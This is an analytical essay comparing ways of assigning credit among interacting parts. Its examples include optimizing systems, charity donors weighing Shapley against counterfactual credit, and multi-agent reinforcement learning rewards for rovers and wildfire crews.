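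Even when a system has a recognizable engine, Flint doesn't expect to be able to say of every component whether it is the optimizer. Filan asked whether a person's liver is an optimizer for making money, since the person couldn't earn any without it. Flint compared this to asking whether a car's fuel pump is the true "engine of locomotion", or whether the planet or the star does the orbiting. He agreed that the whole system needs the liver to work, but thinks there is nothing further to find out about whether the liver is the part doing the optimizing.

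The formulas still produce an answer. A person without a liver earns nothing, and neither does a liver without a person, so the Shapley value credits the liver with half the salary. It also credits half of a tree's growth to its DNA and half to everything else. These figures support Flint's suspicion of such questions, as do Lewontin's and Sober's arguments against assigning shares to interacting causes. Flint's argument is weaker against marginal counterfactuals. "How much would this person earn without a liver?" is a sensible question, and saying that the liver is necessary already answers it.

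The valley and the robot are also less favourable to Flint than the tree is, because we can test each of them alone and see from a recording which one moved the ball. His definition isn't settled either. According to *Defining optimization*, an outline of a research problem in agent foundations (the theory of what agents are), no formal definition of an optimizing system is currently accepted.

### Retargetability as a test for the chooser

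Besides robustness and duality, Flint compares optimizing systems by their *retargetability*. A system is retargetable if a microscopic change can give it a different target while leaving it an optimizing system. Changing a few memory registers gives the robot with the vase a new destination, but no comparable change makes a ball settle at a different place in its valley. Flint puts the tree in between, because changing the shape of its leaves would require editing the DNA in all its cells at once.

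Coalition values can't identify which part is the chooser. If the valley and the robot each succeeded alone in 85 situations, we could swap their labels without changing any of the values. The robot's lead of 54 to 44 doesn't identify it as the chooser either, because with 50 broken robots it trails 30 to 60.

Changing the destination in the robot's memory to a ledge halfway up the slope gives the joint system a new target, provided the robot can carry the ball there and wedge it in place. Getting a rolling ball to stop on the same ledge would require reshaping the hillside. Judged by retargetability, the chooser is therefore the robot, and more precisely its memory.

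We can get a similar result from coalition values if we vary the goal as well as the disturbances. With the ledge as the goal, the valley alone succeeds in 0 situations. Suppose the robot succeeds in 90, with or without the valley. Both rules then give the valley 0 and the robot 90. If there are ten equally likely goals, nine of them ledges like this and the other the bottom, the average Shapley values are 4.4 for the valley and 86.4 for the robot. The valley got more credit in the original calculation because we tested it only on the bottom, the one goal it helps to reach. The review of Flint's essay makes a related complaint about the definition, that an agent must be able to steer a whole class of worlds without knowing beforehand which one it is in.

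The test has some difficulties. Its result depends on the effector, because a robot too weak to push the ball uphill can't redirect it to the ledge, whatever its memory contains. The test can also pick out several places at once. Turning the robot's camera slightly might change the ball's destination as effectively as editing the memory. And a ball balanced on a ridge between two valleys seems to pass without any robot, since a slight breeze determines which valley it ends up in. One could reply that the target was always "the bottom of either valley", but then the result depends on how we describe the target.

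Retargetability also doesn't measure credit, because a robot that could have sent the ball elsewhere is retargetable even if it stood still while the ball rolled down. Flint wouldn't accept the memory registers as the true engine of optimization either, because they do nothing without the rest of the robot. In this report's terms, the registers are the chooser, and how to divide credit for the result between them and the motors remains open.

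### Damping the effects of earlier changes

A different proposal assigns a number to a part without listing situations or goals. *Mathematically Defined Optimization Captures a Lot of Useful Information*, which summarizes a series of posts on the discussion site LessWrong, represents the world as a causal network. Each node has a numerical value, and arrows show which nodes affect which. Take an earlier node p, a later node f and some section A of the network. Now change p very slightly and compare the effect on f in two cases. In one, A responds to the change as it normally would. In the other, A is frozen at the values it had in the actual history. The score is

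Op(A; p, f) = −log [ (df/dp when A responds) / (df/dp when A is frozen) ]

The score is positive if A damps the effect of the change, which makes the ratio less than 1, and negative if A amplifies it. A section that doesn't depend on p, such as a blind policy, scores 0 because freezing it makes no difference. With base-2 logarithms, a score of 1 bit means that A halves the effect.

Suppose the ball is creeping through mud. Each second, the slope moves it back by half its distance from the bottom, and the robot pushes it another quarter of that distance. Starting the ball 1 cm further away leaves it 0.25 cm further away a second later. If the robot were frozen, so that it repeated its original push, the difference would be 0.5 cm. With only the slope's pull frozen it would be 0.75 cm, and with both frozen, 1 cm.

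| Section of the network | Effect when it responds | Effect when it is frozen | Score in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot | 0.25 cm | 0.5 cm | 1.00 |
| Slope | 0.25 cm | 0.75 cm | 1.58 |
| Both | 0.25 cm | 1 cm | 2.00 |

The scores for the robot and the slope add up to 2.58 bits, more than the 2 bits for both, because each score is a marginal counterfactual that compares the full system with the same system when that part is frozen. To divide the 2 bits into shares, we can define each part's value alone as its damping with the other part frozen, which is 1 bit for the slope and 0.42 for the robot. The Shapley values are then 1.29 bits for the slope and 0.71 for the robot. The unit matters again here. In centimetres, the slope removes 0.5 alone, the robot removes 0.25 alone, and together they remove 0.75, so the interaction term is 0 instead of 0.58 bits.

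An advantage of the measure is that it depends only on tiny changes around the actual history. In the earlier example, the robot waits a minute before acting. If the slope is clear and shrinks small differences in the ball's starting position to a thousandth of their size in that minute, the slope scores about 10 bits and the robot 0, which matches what the recording would show. Coalition counterfactuals give both parts 0 here, because either could have done the job.

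The same feature hides the robot's value as a safeguard, because the robot guards against a large disturbance, the barrier, that didn't occur. The summary suggests that extending the measure to a distribution over histories is probably trivial. The mathematics may well be trivial, but we would have to decide how much weight to give the histories with barriers, as we did with the 100 situations.

The formula also has problems when control is perfect. A robot that always puts the ball in the same place reduces the effect to 0 and gets an infinite score. If the slope alone would also have reduced the effect to 0, so that either part could do the job perfectly, the robot's score is 0 divided by 0, which is undefined.

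According to the summary, histories with high scores tend to be good for the section doing the optimizing, but the formula contains no goal. Suppose the robot is broken and the ball rolls down to a barrier and stays there. If small differences in its starting position again shrink to a thousandth of their size, the slope and the barrier together score about 10 bits for holding the ball in the wrong place.

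## Vaccination reminders and clinics: giving credit and choosing what to do

Unlike a motor, a charity may work differently depending on how much credit we give it, because donors use credit to decide where to send their money. Sempere wrote *Shapley values* for such donors, many of them in the effective altruism movement, whose members try to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. One of his examples pairs an expensive programme with a cheap one that depends on it.

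In an example from Sempere with invented numbers, an Indian state of 10 million people spends $60 million on vaccination and reaches 30% of them. A charity then spends $100,000 on reminders, and the rate rises to 35%. The clinics are clearly the effector. The reminders are closest to a chooser because they cost little and affect who turns up, though they don't select an outcome as precisely as a crane operator does.

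Reminders achieve nothing without clinics, so the charity alone is worth 0 percentage points. The government alone is worth 30 and both together are worth 35, so the interaction term is 5. The marginal counterfactuals are 35 points for the government and 5 for the charity, and the Shapley values are 32.5 and 2.5.

Dividing each party's spending by its credit gives a price per vaccination.

| | Government | Charity | Both added up |
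|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual credit, in people | 3,500,000 | 500,000 | 4,000,000 |
| Cost per person credited | $17.14 | $0.20 | $15.03 |
| Shapley value, in people | 3,250,000 | 250,000 | 3,500,000 |
| Cost per person credited | $18.46 | $0.40 | $17.17 |

The $60.1 million paid for 3.5 million vaccinations, at $17.17 each. The Shapley values add up to this total, but the two counterfactual reports add up to 4 million vaccinations, which would be $15.03 each. Once the clinics are open, though, each extra vaccination from the reminders costs 20 cents, not the Shapley price of 40 cents.

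### Ten agencies instead of one government

Sempere then splits the government into ten agencies, each with a budget of $6 million and each necessary for anyone to be vaccinated. The first 3 million vaccinations now need all ten agencies, and the other 500,000 need the charity as well. The charity's Shapley value is 500,000/11, or about 45,000 people, and each agency's is

3,000,000/10 + 500,000/11 ≈ 345,000 people

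(Sempere's formula has 30 million where it should have 3 million, but his answer is right.) The charity's price rises from $0.40 to $2.20, although it did the same work in both versions. An agency's price is $17.37, slightly less than the undivided government's.

Sempere was surprised that the charity still came out cheaper and suggests that this result is robust to different groupings, but it depends on the number of agencies. With k necessary agencies, the charity's price per person credited is $0.20 × (k + 1), while an agency's price stays close to $17. The result therefore holds with ten agencies but not with 85, when the charity costs $17.20 per person credited and an agency costs $17.17. A donor who ranked them by this figure would then prefer the agency.

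Counterfactual prices have the opposite problem. The charity's price stays at $0.20, but each agency can claim all 3.5 million vaccinations for its $6 million, a price of $1.71 each. The eleven credits add up to 35.5 million vaccinations, but the state has only 10 million people.

*Shapley values* raises a related difficulty about comparing causes. Suppose saving a life takes a charity to deliver the help, a group to research the charity, a writer to publicize it and a donor with $5,000. The donor's counterfactual price for a life is $5,000 and the Shapley price is $20,000. If each of the four spent $5,000 and would have to spend it again to save another life, $20,000 is the right price for the four together. If the research and publicity are already paid for and can serve any number of donors, $20,000 is much too high for the next donor. A cause with a hundred necessary contributors would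 look 25 times as expensive as this one by Shapley prices and no more expensive by counterfactual prices, but neither price reflects how much of the work has to be repeated.

### Sempere's case for choosing by Shapley value

Sempere recommends Shapley values partly because they add up, and partly because he thinks people who try to maximize their own counterfactual credit will make worse decisions. In his example, Alice and Bob can fund either the joint project, worth 15 units if both give, or separate projects worth 10 each. Each would get 15 units of counterfactual credit for the joint project and only 10 for a separate one, so counterfactual credit favours the joint project, even though the separate projects would produce 20 units in total.

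The table adds the cases in which they choose differently.

| Alice funds | Bob funds | Total | Alice's counterfactual | Alice's Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| joint project | joint project | 15 | 15 | 7.5 |
| her own | his own | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| her own | joint project | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| joint project | his own | 10 | 0 | 0 |

Alice's choice is easy under Shapley values, because she gets 10 from her own project whatever Bob does and at most 7.5 from the joint one. Sempere has a version with twenty people, who can either work together on a project worth 100 that needs all of them or each do something worth 10 alone. Each person would get a counterfactual credit of 100 from the joint project but a Shapley value of 5, so choosing by Shapley value again leads to the larger total, 200 from the separate projects.

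The fault in the counterfactual rule is narrower than these examples suggest, though. If Bob is funding his own project, Alice gets counterfactual credit of 10 for funding hers and 0 for funding the joint one. The rule favors the joint project only if she expects Bob to fund it, and in that case her money does more good there too, because leaving on her own would cut the total from 15 to 10. Alice and Bob need to switch together, but the rule misses this because it evaluates one person's change at a time.

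Counterfactuals can also lead people to do too little. *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals*, a post that discusses Sempere's argument, describes three teams working on a vaccine, each with an independent 50% chance of success. A team makes the difference only if it succeeds and the other two fail, and the probability of that is 12.5%. These probabilities add up to 37.5% across the three teams, but the chance that at least one team succeeds is 87.5%.

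A commenter on the post supposed that a vaccine is worth 8 units and each attempt costs 2. A team that expects the other two to try sees a gain of 8 × 0.125 = 1 unit for a cost of 2, so it stays out. If all three reason this way, nobody develops a vaccine. The commenter argued that 12.5% is right only when the other two will try, so it can't be right for three teams who are all about to withdraw because of it. I think that is correct, but each team must then forecast what the others will do, and those forecasts depend on one another.

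### When a partner has already committed

The philosopher Toby Ord objected that choosing by Shapley value can lead to the worse option once other people have decided what to do. If Bob has already paid his $1,000 into the joint project, Alice can complete it and create 15 units, or fund her own project and create 10. Her Shapley value is 7.5 for the joint project and 10 for her own, so if she simply picks the higher value, she creates 10 units instead of 15.

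The charity in the vaccination example is in Alice's position, because the clinics are already open. Suppose it could spend its $100,000 on a mobile unit that would vaccinate 300,000 people without anyone's help. The unit would have a Shapley value of 300,000, compared with 250,000 for the reminders, but the state would end up with 3.3 million people vaccinated instead of 3.5 million. If we count the government as ten agencies, even a unit that reached 50,000 people would have a higher Shapley value than the reminders. It would be strange for the charity's choice to depend on the number of agencies.

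In another example from the debate, the other funder is nearly certain to give rather than already committed. You have $5,000. The first project would save three lives, but there is a 99.9% chance that another donor will fund it, and it has no use for a second $5,000. The second project would save one life and has no other donor. If you both fund the first project, either gift would have been enough, so your Shapley value is 1.5 lives, compared with 1 life for funding the second. But giving to the first project saves only 0.003 extra lives on average.

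Ord proposed a hybrid that treats settled choices as part of the environment and calculates Shapley values only among people whose decisions are still "live". With Bob's payment settled, Alice is the only player left, so her Shapley value equals her marginal counterfactual. She gets 15 for completing the joint project and 10 for her own, so she chooses the joint project. Ord would also treat Bob's choice as settled if he hadn't paid yet but was certain to back the joint project for family reasons. The nearly certain donor can be handled in the same way, with 0.1% uncertainty remaining.

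The hybrid leads to the right choice but divides credit oddly. Alice supplies half the money but gets credit for all 15 units because she came second. Sempere had already complained about this in his essay, where Alice deliberately waits for Bob to give first so that she can claim all the credit.

In a follow-up, Sempere replied that the disagreement is about decision theory, the study of what makes a choice rational. Someone who treats other people's commitments as fixed can be manipulated. If Bob wants the joint project for his own reasons, he can pay early and rely on Alice to rescue it, and the total value is 15. If he knew that she would fund her own project regardless, paying early would achieve nothing, and he might as well fund his separate project, which would bring the total to 20. Sempere suggests that people who hold causal decision theory, on which a choice should be judged by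 what it causes, should count only the agents they can causally affect. People who prefer theories that recommend following the best general policy may also count some agents who have already decided.

That reply is somewhat persuasive when the other party can anticipate what you will do. *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals* makes a similar argument about large funders, who give every year and adjust to what others gave the year before, so that nobody really moves last. Its example is the charity recommender GiveWell, which had examined how far its own grants might lead bigger funders to give less. But while repeated giving is a reason to include next year's reactions in the forecast, it isn't obviously a reason to use a figure of 7.5 units, which doesn't come from any forecast of Bob's behaviour. The argument also doesn't apply to the clinics, unless the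 government would have built them differently had it known that the charity might not send reminders.

### Whether maximizing Shapley value maximizes the total

Sempere claims that if everyone maximizes their own Shapley value per dollar, they will together maximize total value per dollar. In his informal proof, he starts with donors who have fixed budgets and can divide them between projects as they like, then treats each dollar as a separate agent. The dollars go first to the projects with the highest Shapley value per dollar, then to the next highest, until the money runs out, and this maximizes the total. Since the Shapley value doesn't depend on the order in which things happen, the original donors would distribute their money in the same way.

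The proof assumes that everyone values the same results, that no money is committed, and that dollars can move to the best project together. It also assumes that a project's credit per dollar shows how much good another dollar would do there, and that we can regroup dollars into donors without changing anyone's choice. The last assumption is false in general because, as we saw, splitting the government into ten agencies can change the charity's choice. Sempere's "order indifference" is the additivity axiom, which concerns adding up tasks, not merging players, so it doesn't justify regrouping donors.

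Moving together matters when people need each other. Suppose the twenty people's joint project is worth 1,000 instead of 100. If all twenty joined, each would get a Shapley value of 50. But anyone who joins alone gets 0, so if they all start on their own projects, worth 10 each, nobody has a reason to move. The total stays at 200, a fifth of what they could achieve, and a more valuable joint project could make that fraction as small as we like. Counterfactual credit leaves them stuck in the same place. *Distributed control and game design* (2019) studies sharing rules for *supermodular* problems, which are convex games like this joint project. It finds that the Shapley value is the best rule for these problems, but that even this rule has very poor guarantees.

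The assumption about credit per dollar fails when people can replace each other, as the three vaccine teams can. If all three go ahead, the expected value is 8 × 0.875 = 7 units, and each team's share is 7/3, or about 2.3. That is more than the cost of 2, so a team that compares its Shapley value with its cost will join. The net result is 7 − 6 = 1 unit. One team would have netted 4 − 2 = 2 units, and two teams 6 − 4 = 2. So Shapley values lead one team too many to join, whereas counterfactuals with the wrong forecast led no team to join.

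The proof still fails if we treat each dollar as an agent. Suppose ten donors have $1,000 each. One project is worth 12 units and can use only $1,000, and nine others are worth 1 unit per $1,000. The best plan is to fund all ten, for a total of 21. But if all $10,000 goes to the first project, each dollar gets 0.0012 units of credit and would get only 0.001 in another project, so the money stays where it is and the total is 12. The credit per dollar is an average over all the money in the project, while the total depends on what the last dollar adds, which here is nothing. Sempere writes in his essay that thinking in terms of marginal cost-effectiveness wouldn't change his conclusion, but in this example it reverses the conclusion.

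*Potential Games are Necessary to Ensure Pure Nash Equilibria* (Gopalakrishnan, Marden and Wierman, 2014) shows how general these failures are. It considers agents who each choose which projects to join and receive a share of what those projects produce. In a *pure Nash equilibrium*, no agent can get more by changing only their own choices. If each agent's share is their marginal contribution, the allocation with the highest total is always an equilibrium, but the shares needn't add up to the total. Shapley shares do add up, and they guarantee that some equilibrium exists, but the best allocation may not be one. In the example with ten donors it isn't, because anyone funding a small project would gain by joining the crowd.

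No other way of dividing the credit avoids this trade-off entirely. *Overcoming the Limitations of Utility Design for Multiagent Systems* proves that if a rule is local, works for systems of any size and gives shares that add up, it can't ensure that the best allocation is an equilibrium. So the Shapley value is unreliable for directing effort partly because its shares add up, which is the property that makes it attractive for dividing credit.

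The damage is sometimes limited. According to *Efficiency and the Redistribution of Welfare*, when people divide their effort among projects with diminishing returns and each project's value is split by the Shapley rule, any equilibrium achieves at least half of the best possible total. The ten donors achieved 12 out of 21, or 57%. A donor might well accept a guarantee of half, but it is much weaker than Sempere's claim.

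Giving credit by marginal contribution doesn't guarantee a good result either. The best allocation is an equilibrium under that rule, but there may be worse ones. For example, Alice and Bob's joint project is an equilibrium with a total of 15, even though there is a better equilibrium with a total of 20.

### Reward, prediction and choice

Much of this disagreement comes from using one number for several purposes. Suppose a neighbouring state wants to predict the effect of reminders there. The best prediction is an extra 5 percentage points if the state has similar clinics and 0 if it has none. The charity's Shapley value of 2.5 points is the average of the two, so it is the right forecast only for someone who thinks the state is equally likely to have clinics or not. The state can easily find out whether it has clinics, and the coalition values are then enough to make the forecast.

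To choose an action, we have to compare the totals that would result from each available action, allowing for how other people would respond. This comparison doesn't use either party's share of the credit. It also differs slightly from the charity's marginal counterfactual, which compares the reminders with the charity doing nothing. The reminders bring in 500,000 people, but if the charity would otherwise send out the mobile unit, choosing the reminders gains only 200,000.

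The debate under *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals* ended close to this position. One commenter argued that the Shapley value only assigns credit, and pointed out that everyone's Shapley values add up to the total, so a group that wants to maximize the total never has to calculate them. The post's author conceded that Shapley values were the wrong tool and edited the post, but added that "just model counterfactuals better" doesn't tell anyone how to cooperate. That complaint seems fair. Alice and Bob each need to know what the other will do, and the best solution is usually for them to talk.

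Shares are most useful for deciding payments afterwards. If a foundation promises $1 for every vaccination, it owes $3.5 million, which the Shapley values divide into $3.25 million for the government and $250,000 for the charity. Paying each party for its counterfactual credit would cost $4 million, or $35.5 million if the government applied as ten separate agencies. Splitting up this way would also let the government exploit Shapley payments, raising its combined share to about $3.45 million at the charity's expense.

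Praise is harder, because coalition values measure effects and not intentions. In an example from a conversation with Sempere, a bus driver drives off a cliff, and Superman catches the bus and delivers the passengers to their destination early. Both of them were necessary for the early arrival, so the driver gets half the credit. Sempere called the example silly, but concluded from it that one has to exclude some agents from the calculation. He also suggested that someone who wants to praise or punish could average the Shapley value over the outcomes the agent had reason to expect, which would presumably give the driver a large negative score.

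People who know that a rule will determine their pay or praise may change what they do, so the rule affects choices even if nobody uses it to make them. Doron-Arad and Mossel (2026), in *It Pays to Brag?*, prove how bad the resulting choices can be. In their model, a creator can obtain a result in several ways, which use different people's work and may differ in value. For instance, a programmer can write a component worth 1 unit from scratch, or use a colleague's library worth 100 units and add nothing to it. (The numbers are invented, but the structure is from their proof.) The Shapley value gives the programmer 1 unit for the first option and 0 for the second, so a programmer who wants credit will write the inferior component.

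Doron-Arad and Mossel show that the result extends beyond the Shapley value to every rule whose credits are never negative, add up to the total, give nothing to people who contribute under none of the options, and satisfy additivity or a weaker condition of diminishing returns. Such a rule can depend only on the coalition values of the option that the creator picked. The colleague's library has the same coalition values whoever decided to use it, so the decision itself gets no credit. Marginal counterfactuals of this kind also give it none, because removing the programmer from the library's coalition values changes nothing. To credit the decision, we would have to make it part of the game, for example by assuming that without the programmer nobody would have adopted the library.

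If we give up additivity and its weaker version, a rule can reward the right choice. Doron-Arad and Mossel describe one that divides the realized value equally among everyone who would have contributed under at least one option. The programmer then gets 50 units for using the library and only half a unit for writing the component. But if the programmer ignores the library, the colleague also gets half a unit for work that nobody used.

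## Rovers that must observe together: the schemes as training signals

The programmer in the last example knew the rule for dividing credit and chose accordingly. A program that learns by reinforcement, called an *agent*, also responds to credit. It tries actions, receives numerical rewards, and gradually shifts towards the actions that brought higher rewards. Researchers can therefore test a credit rule on a team of agents by rewarding each one according to the rule and measuring how well the team learns.

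The simplest reward gives every agent the team's full score. Wolpert and Tumer, in *Optimal Reward Functions in Distributed Reinforcement Learning*, call this the "team game" solution and object that it sidesteps the problem of choosing rewards. Suppose 100 simulated rovers each visit a separate site, and each succeeds half the time, adding 1 to the team's score when it does. The score averages 50 with a standard deviation of 5, so a rover can hardly detect the effect of its own success.

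The *difference reward*, which Wolpert and Tumer introduced in the 1990s, removes this noise. It is the marginal counterfactual used as a reward:

Dᵢ = G(everyone) − G(everyone, with agent i removed or replaced by a default)

where G is the team's score. In the example it is exactly 1 for a rover that succeeds and 0 for one that fails. The second term doesn't depend on what agent i does, so if the others' actions stay the same, a change of action that raises its reward by some amount raises the team's score by the same amount. Wolpert and Tumer's *Optimal Payoff Functions for Members of Collectives* reports that their earlier payoff functions had beaten the shared score in experiments and that two new ones did better still. It doesn't matter here that counterfactual credits can add up to more than the total, because a programmer has no budget of reward to divide.

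### Two, three and four rovers at a site

Now suppose a site counts as observed, for a score of 1, only if at least three rovers are there at once.

| Rovers at the site | Team's score | Difference reward of each | Shapley share of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1/3 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 1/4 |

With three rovers, each is necessary, like the switch and the motor. With four, the team can spare any one of them, so each gets a difference reward of 0. A rover's Shapley share is its average contribution when the four arrive in a random order. The third to arrive completes the observation, and each rover has a 1 in 4 chance of being third, so each gets a quarter of the credit.

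Suppose the fourth rover could observe another site alone for a score of 0.2. Under the difference reward it goes there, since it gets 0 by staying, and the total rises to 1.2. Under the Shapley share it stays, because it gets ¼ by staying, which is more than 0.2. This is the same crowding that kept the ten donors on one project. But under the difference reward all four rovers get 0 by staying, so they might all leave at once.

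Two rovers waiting at a site for a third have done most of what the task needs, but both rules give them the same reward as rovers that went nowhere near it. If 12 untrained rovers each have a 1 in 10 chance of being at the site, at least three are there 11% of the time. If the site needs six, enough rovers are there only about 0.05% of the time, so the team would have almost no successes to learn from.

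### Imagined partners

Rahmattalabi, Chung and Tumer (2016), in *D++*, dealt with this by adding rovers to the counterfactual instead of removing one. The D++ reward is what the team's score would gain from n extra copies of rover i, divided by n:

D++(i, n) = [G(with n copies of i added) − G] / n

The method adds one imagined copy of the rover, then two, and so on, until the reward is no longer 0. It also calculates the ordinary difference reward and uses whichever is higher. A lone rover needs two copies, so it gets ½. Two rovers need one copy, so each gets 1. Three rovers each get the ordinary difference reward of 1, and four each get 0. A rover can now learn to approach the site before any partner has learned to join it.

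The rewards for two waiting rovers add up to 2, although the team has scored nothing. This would make no sense as a division of credit, but it helps the rovers learn where to go.

In the first two experiments, 12 identical robots explored an area with 10 sites, each of which needed three observers in one experiment and six in the other. In two more, nine robots of three types explored 15 sites. Each site needed either one robot of every type or three of one type and one each of the other two. Neural networks controlled the robots and improved by *cooperative coevolution*, with a separate population of networks for each robot. In every round, the program added mutated copies, grouped networks into random teams, scored them and kept the best half. The score used for this selection was the team's score, the difference reward or D++.

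Rahmattalabi and colleagues report that D++ outperformed both alternatives, and that tighter coupling and mixed robot types made learning harder for those two. This is good evidence that the difference reward is too sparse when several robots must act together. The experiments didn't include Shapley credit, which is also 0 until enough robots arrive, so the results don't support using it instead.

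### Partners of a different kind

Giving a rover copies of itself as counterfactual partners doesn't help if the site needs a different type of rover. In *Dirichlet-Multinomial Counterfactual Rewards for Heterogeneous Multiagent Systems*, Dixit, Zerbel and Tumer tested 18 rovers of three types on 10 sites that each needed particular types. The rovers failed to learn to coordinate with either D++'s usual copies or the shared score. This result seems to conflict with the success that Rahmattalabi and colleagues report for mixed teams. The two studies used different team sizes and learning methods, and perhaps also different ways of choosing partners.

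Dixit and colleagues let each rover learn which types of imagined partner tend to produce a reward, starting from a prior belief and updating it with experience. This learning method scored over 40% higher than choosing the types at random. It still worked well with 15 types, whereas teams whose rovers imagined only copies of themselves scored close to 0 once there were more than nine.

With the right imagined partner, D++ gives a chooser and an effector each other's credit. On the flooded field, when D++ adds an imagined pump to a lone controller, the controller gets 10 − 1 = 9 cm, which was the pump's marginal counterfactual. When it adds an imagined controller to a lone pump, the pump gets 10 − 3 = 7 cm, which was the controller's. With identical rovers, the swap would go unnoticed because both credits are the same.

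Aydeniz, Loftin and Tumer (2026), in *Counterfactual Conditional Likelihood Rewards for Multiagent Exploration*, used information instead of imagined partners. Their reward compares how probable a rover's current observation is, given what its teammates currently see, with how probable its previous observation would be given the same teammates' observations. It depends on the difference between the logarithms of these two probabilities. They tested it on a single distant site that needed three, four, five or six rovers, with exactly that many in the team, so every rover was necessary. Teams trained with this reward learned to observe the site, while teams rewarded only for each rover seeing something new did not.

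It is hard to tell which feature of the reward was responsible for the results. According to the explanation, a rover should earn more when its observation fits its teammates' behaviour, but the published algorithm reverses the sign of the difference before using it. The algorithm also multiplies the result, which is always positive, by the site's value whenever a rover comes within range. A rover that arrives alone therefore earns something, as it does under D++. The experiments didn't compare the method with D++, the difference reward or Shapley credit.

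### Training with Shapley credit

*Shapley Q-value* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) was an early attempt to train agents with Shapley-based credit. The main obstacle was the amount of calculation, because the exact formula uses every coalition an agent could join. In a team of 20, each agent can join 2¹⁹ = 524,288 coalitions of the other 19. The difference reward needs only one extra score for each agent.

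Wang and colleagues therefore sampled coalitions as if the agents arrived in random order, and used a neural network to estimate what one more agent would add to each. They replaced the actions of absent agents with zeros in the network's input. They did not run the smaller teams to check these estimates. Training adjusted the networks until the agents' credits added up to a total consistent with the whole team's rewards. This uses the efficiency axiom, but it constrains only the sum, so adding 1 to one agent's credit and subtracting 1 from another's would fit just as well.

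The main rival for our purposes was COMA (counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients). A network predicts the team's future reward for each action an agent could take. The agent's credit is the prediction for its chosen action minus the average prediction for all its actions, weighted by how likely the agent is to choose each. This is a marginal counterfactual whose baseline is the agent's usual behavior, much like replacing the crane operator with a random past lift.

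In the first task, three agents had to spread out over three targets. The Shapley method learned faster than its rivals, although Wang and colleagues thought most of them would have caught up with more training. Sampling more coalitions sped up learning, but sampling just one gave nearly the same final performance, so they used one in the remaining tasks. In the second task, three predators chased a randomly moving prey. The Shapley method again learned fastest, and by the end of training its predators caught the prey in about 25 turns.

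In the third task, cars had to cross road junctions without colliding. The table shows the percentage of runs without a collision. In MADDPG, each agent has a network that predicts the team's reward from all the agents' actions, and in the two independent methods, each agent learns separately.

| Method | Up to 5 cars | Up to 10 cars | Up to 20 cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley Q-value | 93.3 | 89.0 | 87.0 |
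| COMA | 93.0 | 82.5 | 85.3 |
| MADDPG | 93.7 | 87.9 | 84.2 |
| Independent DDPG | 93.1 | 84.2 | 65.0 |
| Independent A2C | 65.0 | 67.5 | 60.9 |

The Shapley method beats the next best by 1.1 points with up to 10 cars and by 1.7 with up to 20. If each figure comes from 1,000 test runs, as the description appears to mean, the standard error of such a gap is about 1.5 points, not counting random variation in training. The results therefore show that Shapley-based credit can train a team about as well as the best alternatives of its time, but not that it is better.

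To check that the credit was fair, Wang and colleagues measured the correlation between each predator's credit and its closeness to the prey. It was 0.32 for the Shapley method, 0.13 for COMA and 0.05 or less for the others. Closeness is a sensible thing to reward, but a comparison with exact Shapley values would have been a better test, and it was feasible because three predators form only eight coalitions. None of the three tasks required several agents in one place, and any one predator could make the capture.

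Their theoretical case for the Shapley value relies on the *core*, the set of divisions under which no group gets less than it could achieve alone. In convex games the Shapley value always lies in the core, a result that *A Historical Interaction-Enhanced Shapley Policy Gradient Algorithm for Multi-Agent Credit Assignment* (2025) also uses. But the game is not convex when four rovers are at a site that needs three. Any three could score 1 without the fourth, yet their Shapley shares add up to only ¾. No other division gives every trio at least 1 either, so the core is empty.

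Later work has tried to avoid learning so many coalition values. Both *Shapley Machine* (2025) and *An Axiomatic Framework for Reinforcement Learning in Open Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) call instability a notorious problem of Shapley-based learning, and try to train credits that satisfy the axioms without computing the formula.

Zhao and Xie (2025) instead extend the counterfactual to groups in *Multi-level Advantage Credit Assignment for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. They write the team's reward as a sum of pieces, one for each set of agents that must cooperate to obtain it, like the joint pieces in the proof of the Shapley formula. For four rovers where any three will do, the pieces are 1 for each of the four possible trios and −3 for all four together. A rover's share is 3 × ⅓ − 3 × ¼ = ¼, as before.

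Removing one of the four rovers doesn't change the score, but removing any two reduces it to zero, so a counterfactual that removes pairs detects a contribution that removing one rover misses. Zhao and Xie's method combines three counterfactuals, which vary the actions of the agent alone, the agent and its most closely correlated teammates, and the whole team. It replaces these actions with the agents' usual ones instead of removing agents. They report better results than earlier methods on two sets of StarCraft battles, with larger gains on the harder set. Counterfactuals for groups don't help when only two rovers are waiting, because removing rovers from a failed attempt doesn't show which others were missing.

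### Exact and learned counterfactuals at a wildfire

Most of these methods estimate their counterfactuals, so a poor result might come from the estimate rather than the credit rule. *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark* (Moghaddasi, 2026) separates these two causes with a simulated fire that can restart from any moment with the same random events. Four hand crews, two bulldozers and two aircraft fight the fire on a 64-by-64 grid. To calculate an agent's difference reward, the simulator replays one step without that agent's water or firebreak and measures how much more burns.

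Moghaddasi kept the learning algorithm fixed and changed the reward. The burn score, which measures how long the cells burned on average, was 26.6% with the shared reward and 20.9% with the difference reward. In all eight sets of runs with matching random seeds, the difference reward did better than both the shared reward and a reward for treating cells on or next to the fire. Credit from a COMA-style network did no better than the shared reward.

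The difference reward trained agents well here, even though an agent that repeats a teammate's work gets 0, like each of the four rovers. This is probably because one crew can usually slow the fire a little without help, so most useful actions earn some reward immediately. The reward also leaves out some interactions. A ground crew standing too close can block an aircraft's drop, but the replay still counts the drop as blocked, so the crew loses no credit for blocking it.

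The learned credit failed even though the networks predicted the team's results well, explaining about 90% of the variation. Moghaddasi replayed each of an agent's 20 possible actions to the end of the fire and found that the networks' credits were 9 to 42 times too large. A network can predict results well and still misjudge the effect of one action. For example, if results have a standard deviation of 10 points and prediction errors have a standard deviation of 3, the network explains 91% of the variance, but a typical error is 30 times the effect of an action that changes the result by 0.1 points. The training data also include only the outcome of the action the agent took on each occasion. The effects of the other actions have to be estimated from other occasions, just as nobody could learn a motor's importance from records in which it never failed.

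The networks also ranked the 20 actions in nearly the same order for hand crews, bulldozers and aircraft, although a bulldozer can clear three cells where a hand crew clears one. This suggests that trying to learn the credit of a chooser and an effector from the team's results alone may fail.

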